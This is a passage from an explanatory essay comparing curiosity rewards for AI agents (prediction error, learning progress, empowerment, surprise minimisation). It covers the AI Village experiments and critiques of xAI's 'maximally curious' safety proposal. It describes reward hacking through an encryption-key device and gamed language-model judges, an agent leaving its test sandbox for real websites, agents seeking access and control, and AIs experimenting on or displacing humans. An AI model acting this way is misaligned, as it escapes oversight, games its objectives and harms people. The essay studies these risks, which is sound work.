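A human account, Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, corroborates the agents' main choices but makes them look less free. The agents' previous assignment was to complete as many games as possible in a week. Opus 4 had spent most of that week on 2048, Opus 4.1 had ended it on Sudoku, and o3 was already hunting for the spreadsheet. So at least three agents spent their free week continuing what they had been doing. Binksmith partly blames o3's search on old to-do items still in its memory. A novelty bonus would have rewarded all three for trying something new.

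When the organisers repeated the experiment in October 2025, they asked the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, and reminded them that "there's a whole Internet out there". AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that the agents made computer-generated art, a news digest and a comparison of online courses, and tried to build a bot to fetch NASA's daily astronomy picture. In December, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), one agent wrote to people about AI consciousness, while others catalogued supposed computer faults until an organiser told them that most were their own input errors.

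By February 2026, newer models were taking part. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) says that they built a 487-event timeline of the Village's history, and that one agent wrote 52 essays, mostly about how groups of agents work together. They also discovered that they had been wrong to believe only administrators could publish their websites, a mistake that had held up their work for weeks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised these weeks too. The summaries don't describe any agent drifting towards extreme material or getting lost on an endless site. The agents had access to the whole web but mostly made things, many of them about themselves. However, the organisers' messages steered them, and a short summary could easily leave out a lot of browsing. The 2025 results may also be out of date, because AI Village's review of that year reports that models from the spring abandoned goals for spreadsheets,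 while those from the winter stayed on task.

The supposed faults suggest a problem for a curiosity reward. An agent that often misses the button it is aiming for will often be surprised by what happens next. Until its world model learned where its clicks really landed, it would get more prediction-error reward than a careful agent on the same page. This is an inference, since the Village agents had no such reward.

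### Rewarding prediction error

A few systems combine language models with a reward for prediction error. In Niu's desktop agent, which got stuck on news items and video sites, the language model itself received the reward. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to predict what will happen next in a text game and another to write hypotheses meant to improve those predictions. A separate, much smaller neural network explores the game and receives the curiosity reward, so the prediction errors train this network but not the language model that made them.

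In the game, water turns seeds into plants, and plants turn baby animals into adults. The researchers scored how much the hypotheses improved the language model's predictions during training, where 0 means no improvement and 1 is perfect:

| Explorer | Moving to an object | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
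| Rewarded for learning progress on each event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Random moves | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Raw prediction error gave the best results on the harder events, although the noisy-TV experiments would suggest the opposite. Levy and colleagues explain that the game's most complex events are also the hardest for the language model to predict. Moving to an animal involves only that animal, while growing a large animal involves two plants and a baby animal. High error therefore led the explorer towards the events it most needed to see. They don't expect complexity and prediction error to line up this way in more complex environments. On the web, the least predictable page may be random text.

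Learning progress failed because of how they measured it. The reward was the size of the change in the language model's prediction when its hypotheses changed:

reward = |log p(outcome, under the old hypotheses) − log p(outcome, under the new hypotheses)|

If the system accepts no new hypotheses, every action earns zero reward. The system tried five candidate hypotheses per round, and the share it accepted fell from about 20% to 2%. If each candidate had the same independent chance of being accepted, the share of rounds with any change would fall from about two-thirds to one in ten. With so little reward to learn from, the explorer went back to moving almost randomly. Averaging the reward over types of event delayed this, but the researchers had to define those types by hand.

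The successful explorer didn't give the language model a general understanding of the game either. When Levy's group reworded the game's messages, for example by changing "You are standing on the water" to "The water is beneath you", the hypotheses no longer helped the model predict how anything grew. Many of the hypotheses were just copied examples.

Amayuelas and colleagues nevertheless count WorldLLM as meeting their four basic conditions. An agent can therefore qualify as curious even if its reward would keep it watching a noisy television.

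In WorldLLM, the explorer learned to grow plants and animals when rewarded for prediction error, but mostly walked from object to object when rewarded for learning progress on each event. On the island, removing the curious persona had no such visible effect, and telling Engländer's agents to be curious barely changed how often they opened the solution. These systems are too different to compare the effects directly, but prompts and rewards also work differently. A prompt is text the model reads and doesn't change its weights, whereas a reward used in training strengthens whatever the agent did before a surprise, including behavior nobody would have thought to put in a prompt. What agents did on the island and in the AI Village is therefore weak evidence of what a browsing agent trained on prediction error would do.

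## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe when he introduced his new company xAI in July 2023. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would be pro-humanity, because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, which he thought were probably less interesting even combined.

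The proposal is partly sound. An AI that destroyed humanity could learn nothing more from it and could not undo the loss, so an AI that still had a lot to learn from people would have a reason to preserve them. The knowledge-seeking agent likewise had a reason to read the web archive before risking its deletion.

Musk preferred this plan to programming morality explicitly. NBC San Diego reports that he thought explicit programming would require judgment calls. He asked whose morality it would be. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) saw little evidence of such flips. He added that if they did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

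The remarks quoted in these articles describe an aim but not a training method, so it is unclear whether xAI would compute a curiosity reward or simply reward answers that sounded curious. In July 2025, Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. That forecast is about AI in general and doesn't clarify the training method.

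### Schmidhuber's prediction

Schmidhuber, who proposed several of the formulas in earlier sections, has made a related prediction. The Hindu used it as the headline of a 2017 interview, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. He told BCG, a consulting firm, that people need not fear very intelligent AIs, because most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves.

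But Juergen Schmidhuber expects AIs' interest in people to fade. In his Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he said that AIs would be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest once they understood it. They would then find other AIs the most interesting sources of information. An AI that had lost interest in people might leave them alone, but it might also want the land and energy they use.

Schmidhuber doesn't claim that curiosity guarantees safety. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because users will give AIs many different goals.

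### How long people would stay interesting

Alexander also expects an AI to lose interest in human flourishing. Scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might similarly study human flourishing for a while and then move on.

In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent makes compression progress when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that replaces much of a long record of falling apples.

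*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) examines when past progress predicts more to come. Under two of its three sets of assumptions, the chance of another discovery roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity that the agent explores without success. After ten such bits, the chance is about a thousandth of its starting value. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly affect it. An agent that followed this rule would therefore drop a subject after a long search without a discovery, however much it had once learned from it.

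The proofs involve computing times that no real machine could reach. To check the pattern in practice, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length on three simple computing systems, about 2.3 billion programs in the largest test. Expected progress again shrank as the period without progress grew.

However, they think living systems may be an exception. They describe biology, weather and climate as an "almost endless well of regularities", in which each discovery uncovers new puzzles. This is probably the best support for Musk's view that people would stay interesting. But they expect the same of some fractals and of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules), which an AI could run on a computer without keeping anybody alive.

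Musk's comparison with Mars leaves out the strongest alternatives to humanity, which are the new things a powerful AI could build from the matter and energy that people use. Humanity would have to be more interesting than any of them. Alexander's example is a planet of intelligent lizard-people, which might appeal to an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years.

### A million zeros and a secret key

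Random noise is an even cheaper competitor if the reward is surprisal, as the television experiments showed. Compression progress avoids that problem. Schmidhuber points out that a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring, because neither allows the agent to find a shorter description. His reward is:

reward = bits the old compressor needs − bits the new compressor needs

The agent must test both compressors on the same data, namely everything it has observed so far.

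Schmidhuber once proposed compression progress as the right goal for an advanced AI, suggesting that it would lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was in the audience, recalls his objection in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk. He argued that an AI could make far more compression progress by building a device that encrypts simple data and later reveals the key.

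Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random key of 256 bits. The result looks like a million coin tosses, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the encrypted message with the key, a decryption program and a note that the original was all zeros. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the reward is about 990,000 bits. The next message has a new key, but the agent already has the program, so the reward is even larger:

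| Situation | Old compressor | New compressor | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First message | about 1,000,000 bits | about 10,300 bits | about 990,000 bits |
| Each later message, with a new key | about 1,000,000 bits | about 300 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Later message, if the agent already knew the key | about 300 bits | about 300 bits | 0 |

The agent can repeat this for as long as the device runs, and people would struggle to provide as much compression progress. At the 5.4 bits per token measured earlier for ordinary web text, one revealed key provides as much as the total surprisal of 185,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. Only part of a novel's surprisal could ever become compression progress.

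Even if the agent already knows that every message consists of zeros, it can't shorten the encrypted version without the key. At a billion billion keys a second, finding the right one would take about 10⁵¹ years on average. The reward disappears only if the agent knows the key in advance, so the device has to choose the key where the agent can't see it.

Unlimited computing power would also defeat the trick, because the agent could always find the shortest description without being told the key. But its compressor would never improve on anything it had observed, so it would make no compression progress by observing people either. Schmidhuber's reward is meant for observers with limited computing power, and the trick works on them. He also describes a version that adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length. If decrypting the message takes 1,000 times as long as copying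 it, this adds only about 10 bits.

A designer could test the compressors on the next message instead of on past data. If every message used a new key, the reward would vanish, because knowing one key would not help the agent predict a message that used another. But if the device kept using each key for a while after revealing it, the agent would also get better at predicting new messages, and the reward would return. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's advice to favour whatever produced progress most recently would worsen the problem, because a device that revealed a key every minute would always be a recent source of progress.

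This calculation is about the formula, and a real agent would first have to build or find such a device. Someone who wanted to hold the agent's attention could publish encrypted pages on the web and post the keys later. Schmidhuber does not address the objection in the Q&A.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people who propose a goal for an AI tend to check only the attractive ways of achieving it. The AI may search far more options. It might also do useful science until it can build the device, so its early behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

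### What happens to the people

Even if people were the best available subject, being studied might not be good for them. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this curiosity usually harms the flies. He imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, or one that dissects a few thousand people and then studies simulations.

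These scenarios are speculative, but the formulas support the concern behind them, because none includes the welfare of the person studied. Suppose an AI is 99% sure how a town would react to a public holiday but only 50% sure how it would react to losing its water supply. If the town has two possible reactions to each event, and the AI is uncertain only because it doesn't know the town well enough, it would learn 0.08 bits on average from the holiday and 1 bit from cutting off the water.

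Curiosity can sometimes favour gentler treatment, because a researcher who wants to know how people normally live has to leave them mostly undisturbed. But the researcher only needs to do this for a sample of people. A random sample of about 10,000 is enough to estimate what share of a population has some trait to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, whether the population is a city of a million or a world of eight billion. An AI with many detailed questions would need a larger sample, but it could probably answer most of those questions without preserving everyone.

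### Making an AI curious and keeping it curious

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI for exploring jungles and sending probes to Neptune. The AI might learn to value discovery, or it might learn to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, since both goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Once powerful enough, an AI with the second goal might empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Orseau warned of a similar mistake when he distinguished seeking knowledge from wanting to predict the whole future.

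Alexander also thinks it is safer to build an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to hurt people. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity might not obey. This is a strong practical point, but it assumes the owner can make the AI follow orders reliably, which Alexander says researchers haven't achieved yet either.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would become curious on its own. It argues that an AI needs information but doesn't need to enjoy discovery, because the AI can calculate how much an answer would improve its decisions (the value of information).

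Suppose an AI must choose between two building sites. The south site is certainly worth 60. The north site is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, so its expected value is 50. Without a survey, the AI chooses the south site and gets 60. If a survey first reveals the north site's value, the AI gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average, so the survey is worth 20. A survey that couldn't change the choice would be worth nothing, however surprising its results.

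An AI could also learn that investigations that seem useless sometimes turn out to be useful, and set aside time for them. The supplement compares adding a love of discovery to such an AI to giving a person a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The person already opens car doors when it is useful, so the pill might only encourage them to open doors unnecessarily.

This argument is strong against the idea that curiosity arises automatically, but weaker against Musk's proposal, because he wants to train the AI to be curious. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might replace its curiosity with the more efficient calculation. But they also argue that an AI would normally refuse to change what it ultimately cares about, which should protect a genuine love of knowledge too. The proposal would therefore depend on whether training made discovery a goal in itself or only a habit that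 served other goals. An AI with only the habit would study people for as long as the answers improved its decisions.

### The formula that comes closest

Information gain, as the ideal knowledge-seeking agent calculates it, comes closest to making Musk's premise true. This agent ignores noise, including new keys from the encryption device once it knows how the device works. It would have a reason to keep people alive, but only until it could learn more by using their resources for something else, and that reason would not rule out harmful experiments. The approximations that real computers can run could also reintroduce some of the loopholes.

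Some researchers instead use human judgement, by asking a language model trained on human writing which tasks are interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that this predicts what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what would teach an AI the most. That might be an advantage for Musk's purpose, because people find other people interesting, although they are also fascinated by wars and disasters. But the protection would then come from human preferences, and xAI would have to decide whose preferences to use, much as it would have to decide whose morality to use.

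## The curiosity formulas compared on one small hazardous web

The experiments in earlier sections tested different formulas on different hazards, so their results are hard to compare. This section compares the formulas on the same six invented web pages. The comparison is only an illustration, since the numbers don't come from an experiment and the agents are much simpler than real ones.

### Six pages and three rewards

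Each page has some noise, which is prediction error that never goes away, and a learnable part, which halves with every visit. After n earlier visits:

error = noise + learnable part ÷ 2ⁿ

The form stands for any irreversible action, such as placing an order. It has the largest learnable part because the agent doesn't know what submitting it will do, and no noise because the result is always the same. On the forum, the agent can read, with a noise of 2, or post something provocative, which raises the noise to 5.

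Learning progress is half the remaining learnable part, because the next visit removes that much. The novelty bonus is 1/√(n + 1), so it starts at 1 for every page. Each page of generated text counts as new.

| Page (noise, learnable part) | Prediction error, first visit | Prediction error, after ten visits | Learning progress, first visit | Learning progress, after ten visits | Novelty bonus, after ten visits |
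| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Endless generated text (1, 1) | 2 | 1.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Textbook (0, 8) | 8 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| Shocking archive (1, 6) | 7 | 1.006 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Forum, reading (2, 2) | 4 | 2.002 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Forum, provoking (5, 2) | 7 | 5.002 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Irreversible form (0, 10) | 10 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

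The agent goes to the irreversible form first under both prediction error and learning progress. After ten visits to each page, the prediction-error reward is highest for provoking the forum, or for the random numbers if the agent can't post. The learning-progress reward is still highest for the form, though by then its rewards are tiny. The novelty bonus is highest for the generated text.

Suppose each agent always picks the action with the highest next reward. The prediction-error agent submits the form, opens the textbook, and then visits the archive and provokes the forum in either order, since both give 7. After that it provokes the forum forever, because each further post gives slightly more than 5, while submitting the form again would give exactly 5.

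The learning-progress agent never opens the random numbers, but it submits the form on its first, fourth and seventh clicks. Submitting the form is irreversible, and this agent does it more often than the one that got stuck on the random numbers.

This result doesn't depend much on the form being the most instructive page. If the form's learnable part were only 1, the learning-progress agent would still submit the form by the eleventh click, once the other pages had become familiar. The prediction-error agent would never submit it, because provoking the forum would always give a larger reward.

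A novelty agent that breaks ties at random eventually visits every page once, including the form, and then stays with the generated text. Random network distillation bases its bonus on content, so the bonus for that text would shrink as the text became familiar. The ideal information-gain agent would ignore the random numbers but also have a reason to submit the form.

### Disagreement among several models

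Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the single world model with five. Each model started with different weights and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's reward was the variance of their predictions:

reward = average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction

The five models make different predictions about an unfamiliar page, and their predictions converge as they learn. On a page of random numbers, the best prediction is the average. All five models learn to predict it, so the reward fades even though they are still wrong on every visit.

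Pathak's group tested this with handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the random digits, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in the maze with a television and remote control, though the two did about equally well without the television.

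*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn without a task reward, describes disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy TV once the agent has explored the noise thoroughly, but that can take a while. Suppose each model predicts the average of the random numbers in its sample, and error is measured as squared distance. After n visits, the models' disagreement about the random numbers is roughly 4/n, or 0.4 after ten visits. If their disagreement about the form matches the form's remaining learnable error, it is only 0.01 by then, so the agent would still prefer the noise.

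Results from a car simulation are consistent with this. Hou and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for disagreement covered 91% of the tracked regions when the simulation had no control that produced noise, and 61% when it had one. Their learning-progress method covered 77% without the control and 67% with it. That method's results with the noise varied widely over five runs, so its six-point lead is weak evidence that it handles noise better.

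Disagreement is also expensive, which is one reason Bhaskara and Wang left it out of their grid test. A designer might try to save money by starting all five models from the same pretrained language model, but the copies would have the same gaps in their knowledge. They could all confidently and wrongly predict a harmless confirmation page, and the agent would then get almost no reward for finding out.

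The formula's reward doesn't depend on what happens after the click, so a program can calculate it beforehand, which could help with safety. Pathak and colleagues used this feature to train a robot arm more efficiently. With unfamiliar objects, the arm touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions. Nobody appears to have tried this on the web, but a designer could use the same calculation to find the buttons that attract the agent most and have a person check them first.

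### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next action and its next observation, meaning the most bits the observation could reveal about the action under any way of choosing actions. If the agent can click any of 16 links and each opens a different, predictable page, empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

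Archive and Shuffle, the two links from the first section, show how randomness reduces it:

| Links on the page | Empowerment |
| --- | --- |
| Two links to two different fixed pages | 1 bit |
| Archive and Shuffle | 0.72 bits |
| Two Shuffle links | 0 bits |

When the two links are Archive and Shuffle, any page other than Archive's must have come from Shuffle, but Archive's page could have come from either. When both links are Shuffle, the agent's choice makes no difference. An empowerment agent is therefore not drawn to the page of random numbers.

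The form's empowerment depends on what the agent can do after submitting it, not on the noise and learnable parts. If the form opened an administrator's panel with 64 working commands, the agent would have 6 bits of empowerment there. If the form closed the agent's account and left a blank page, the agent would have none. An agent that could foresee these results would submit the first form and avoid the second. Empowerment can therefore make an agent careful about losing its own options, but it also gives the agent a reason to acquire access and control.

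Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured empowerment on test websites without using it as a reward. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration site. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (The negative value comes from the estimation method.)

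An agent trained to maximise this estimate could also learn to leave its test environment. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, the Qwen model went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment even though it did badly at its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received varied error messages. Song and colleagues treat both results as limits of the measure, but using it as a reward would reinforce both behaviours.

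People could also be a source of empowerment if they reacted in distinct and predictable ways to what the agent wrote. The agent would then have a reason to steer people instead of just surprising them. This follows from the definition of empowerment, but these tests did not cover it.

### Curiosity against control

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested information gain and empowerment in a grid with walls, ice that moved the agent unpredictably, and lava that ended the episode. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

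Over 10,000 steps, the information-gain agent made the most discoveries. It also often risked death, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slipped into the lava. The empowerment agent avoided death by staying where it started. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than agents rewarded for either one alone.

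This is the best evidence that a second reward can make curiosity safer. But the combined agent avoided uncontrollable places only after recognising them, and it could start again after dying. On the web, an agent may do damage the first time it submits a form, with no way to undo the submission.

The benefit was smaller for Dreamer, an agent that learns its world model from images. Dreamer's version of information gain also kept it watching randomly moving walls, which an ideal information-gain agent would ignore. This is probably because the formula measures how much an image changes the agent's belief about its current situation, not about how the world works. The agent would therefore keep getting 1 bit of reward per toss of a fair coin, as it does with surprisal, because it learns which side is up each time.

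In further tests, Mantiuk and colleagues found that agents trained with novelty or information gain adapted better to new predictable grids, while those trained with empowerment did better in random ones. On the six-page web, an agent seeking empowerment would favour a textbook with working chapter links over the random numbers, but if it already had plenty of options, it might never open anything unfamiliar.

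### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people with agents in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They gave 26 children and 24 adults up to 20 minutes to play, with no goal or visible score. They then measured three things:

- entropy, or how evenly the player's visits were spread over different situations
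- information gain, which they approximated by how seldom the player had tried an action in a situation before
- empowerment, calculated from the results of the player's own actions

Adults who made more progress in the game scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Children who made more progress scored higher on entropy and empowerment, but not consistently on information gain. The 2025 preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues), had reported a link with progress only for entropy and empowerment, in both adults and children.

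The team suggests that children tried many actions that did nothing. Each counted as new information but brought no progress. A web agent could collect the same kind of reward by clicking on parts of a page that aren't links.

The researchers also trained agents for a million steps each. One had a reward based on entropy and another had one inspired by information gain. Adults explored further than both in an average of only about 2,700 actions, but they had a lifetime of experience to draw on. The information-gain agent did about as well as the children on every score except map coverage. The entropy agent had lower entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues think it may have pursued meaningless variation in the details of its observations, which their own measure ignored.

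No agent in the study was trained on empowerment because calculating it took too much compute. The human results therefore don't show that such an agent would explore well, nor do they show that people were seeking empowerment. A player who makes a pickaxe gains new options whatever the reason for making it. The measure also tends to grow with more play, because it adds up empowerment over all the situations a player has experienced.

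In the game, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The team suggests using entropy to guide early exploration and empowerment later. On the web, entropy might never level off, because there would always be another kind of page to visit.

### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

Some researchers reverse the sign and reward an agent for avoiding surprises. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used this reward:

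reward = log p(current observation, given what the agent has seen in this episode)

"SMiRL: Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning in Unstable Environments" argues that realistic environments produce plenty of surprises on their own, so an agent rewarded for novelty can collect its reward just by watching, while one rewarded for stability has to learn useful skills. In Tetris, an agent rewarded for stability cleared rows to keep the board familiar, and it learned to play almost perfectly without any reward from the game. Agents rewarded for prediction error or novelty made increasingly varied patterns of blocks.

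A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, but under the novelty-seeking rewards it jumped off, which made its falls more varied. The episode then restarted, so it lost little by jumping.

The standard objection to minimising surprise is the dark room problem. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, points out that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would "stay in a dark room and never come out". *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in a maze, where an agent minimising surprise stood still.

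On the six-page web, a short-sighted agent that minimised prediction error would choose the generated text, which has the lowest initial error, and never leave. A patient agent would do better with the textbook, which would produce 16 units of error in total while the agent learned it and almost none afterwards. The generated text would produce at least 1 unit per visit for ever. The patient agent would therefore keep rereading the textbook after learning it. A blank page would give both agents even less error.

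Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Most animals expect to eat and drink, so being shut in a dark room would surprise them. This answers the objection for animals, but a web agent has such expectations only if its designer supplies them. Berseth and colleagues did something similar in Tetris by adding chosen board patterns to the agent's record of familiar states, and the agent built boards that resembled them. A web agent's designer could add records of ordinary, careful browsing, but the agent would then mostly imitate them.

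Surprise minimisation wouldn't necessarily make an agent harmless to others. In another of Hugessen's tests, the surprise-minimising agent caught butterflies because their random movements created new situations, while an agent rewarded for maximising surprise left them free. By a loose analogy, a surprise minimiser with moderator powers might delete unpredictable posts or ban the people who wrote them.

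Hugessen's group also built an agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise. It learns to favour whichever makes its level of surprise differ more from that of a randomly acting agent. The agent solved the maze and avoided the dark room. On a forum, however, it could learn to provoke people or silence them, depending on which had the larger effect on its level of surprise.

### Interest judged by a language model

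Another option is to ask a language model how interesting a page or action is and use its answer as the reward. The model could recognise that a textbook is worth more than random numbers without the agent having to visit either ten times. Unlike the other formulas, this one can also include instructions, so a model told to avoid irreversible actions could recognise a purchase form and give it a low score.

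The GitLab explorer built by Nica's group provides some of the best evidence from a realistic website. It used GPT-4o to choose among its most novel actions, and it explored the empty site far better than an agent that only followed links. But the explorer also used a separate novelty calculation and could fill in forms, so the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4o's judgement contributed. Nica's group also didn't train an agent to maximise that judgement.

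Training an agent for high scores would encourage it to find pages the judge overrates. Hong's red-teaming agent similarly earned rewards from its classifier's mistakes. Page authors could also try to raise their pages' scores by hiding instructions to the judge or imitating a serious article. In the test with Poison Fountain documents, language models were much worse than people at spotting defects.

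The judge would also need a record of what the agent had already seen. Without that record, the judge might rate the shocking archive 7 out of 10 on the first visit and again on the hundredth.

### Formulas and hazards

In the table below, "experiment" means researchers observed the behaviour in a game, simulation or similar test. "Proved" means a theorem establishes it under stated assumptions, and "inferred" means it follows from the formula or a related result. Applying any of these results to the live web is a further inference.

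| Formula | Noise | Endless pages | Extreme content | Provocation | Irreversible acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | Gets stuck (experiment; proved for surprisal) | Stays if the text is random (inferred) | Drawn to it while it is hard to predict (inferred) | Provokes if that makes replies less predictable (inferred) | Jumps off a simulated cliff (experiment) |
| Learning progress | Leaves, sometimes slowly (experiment) | Leaves after learning the pattern (inferred) | Drawn to it while learning (inferred) | Provokes while it can learn from the reactions (inferred) | Tries them if they are instructive (inferred) |
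| Novelty bonus | Can get stuck if each random image counts as new (experiment; proved for visit counts) | Stays if each address counts as new (inferred) | Samples it as often as other kinds of page (inferred) | Provokes if new replies count as new states (inferred) | Returns to deadly obstacles (experiment) |
| Information gain, ideal agent | Ignores it (proved) | Leaves after learning the pattern (inferred) | Drawn to it while learning (inferred) | Provokes while it can learn from the reactions (inferred) | Avoids traps that end its learning (proved), but may harm others (inferred) |
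| Information gain, practical versions | Can get stuck (experiment) | May stay if it mistakes noise for information (inferred) | Drawn to it while learning (inferred) | May keep provoking random replies (inferred) | Often risks death (experiment) |
| Disagreement | Leaves, sometimes slowly (experiment) | Leaves once the models agree (inferred) | Drawn to it while the models disagree (inferred) | Provokes while the models disagree about the reactions (inferred) | Tries them if the models disagree about the result (inferred) |
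| Empowerment | Avoids it (experiment) | Stays if many links have distinct, predictable results (inferred) | No special attraction (inferred) | Seeks people it can steer (inferred) | Avoids deadly lava (experiment), but seeks acts that give it more control (inferred) |
| Surprise minimisation | Avoids or suppresses it (experiment) | May stay if the pages are repetitive (inferred) | Avoids it while unfamiliar (inferred) | May silence unpredictable people (inferred) | Avoids simulated falls (experiment), but may remove sources of surprise permanently (inferred) |
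| Interest judged by a language model | Probably avoids obvious noise (inferred) | May stay if the text is fluent (inferred) | Depends on the judge's tastes and instructions (inferred) | Depends on the judge's instructions (inferred) | Avoids those the judge recognises and marks down (inferred) |
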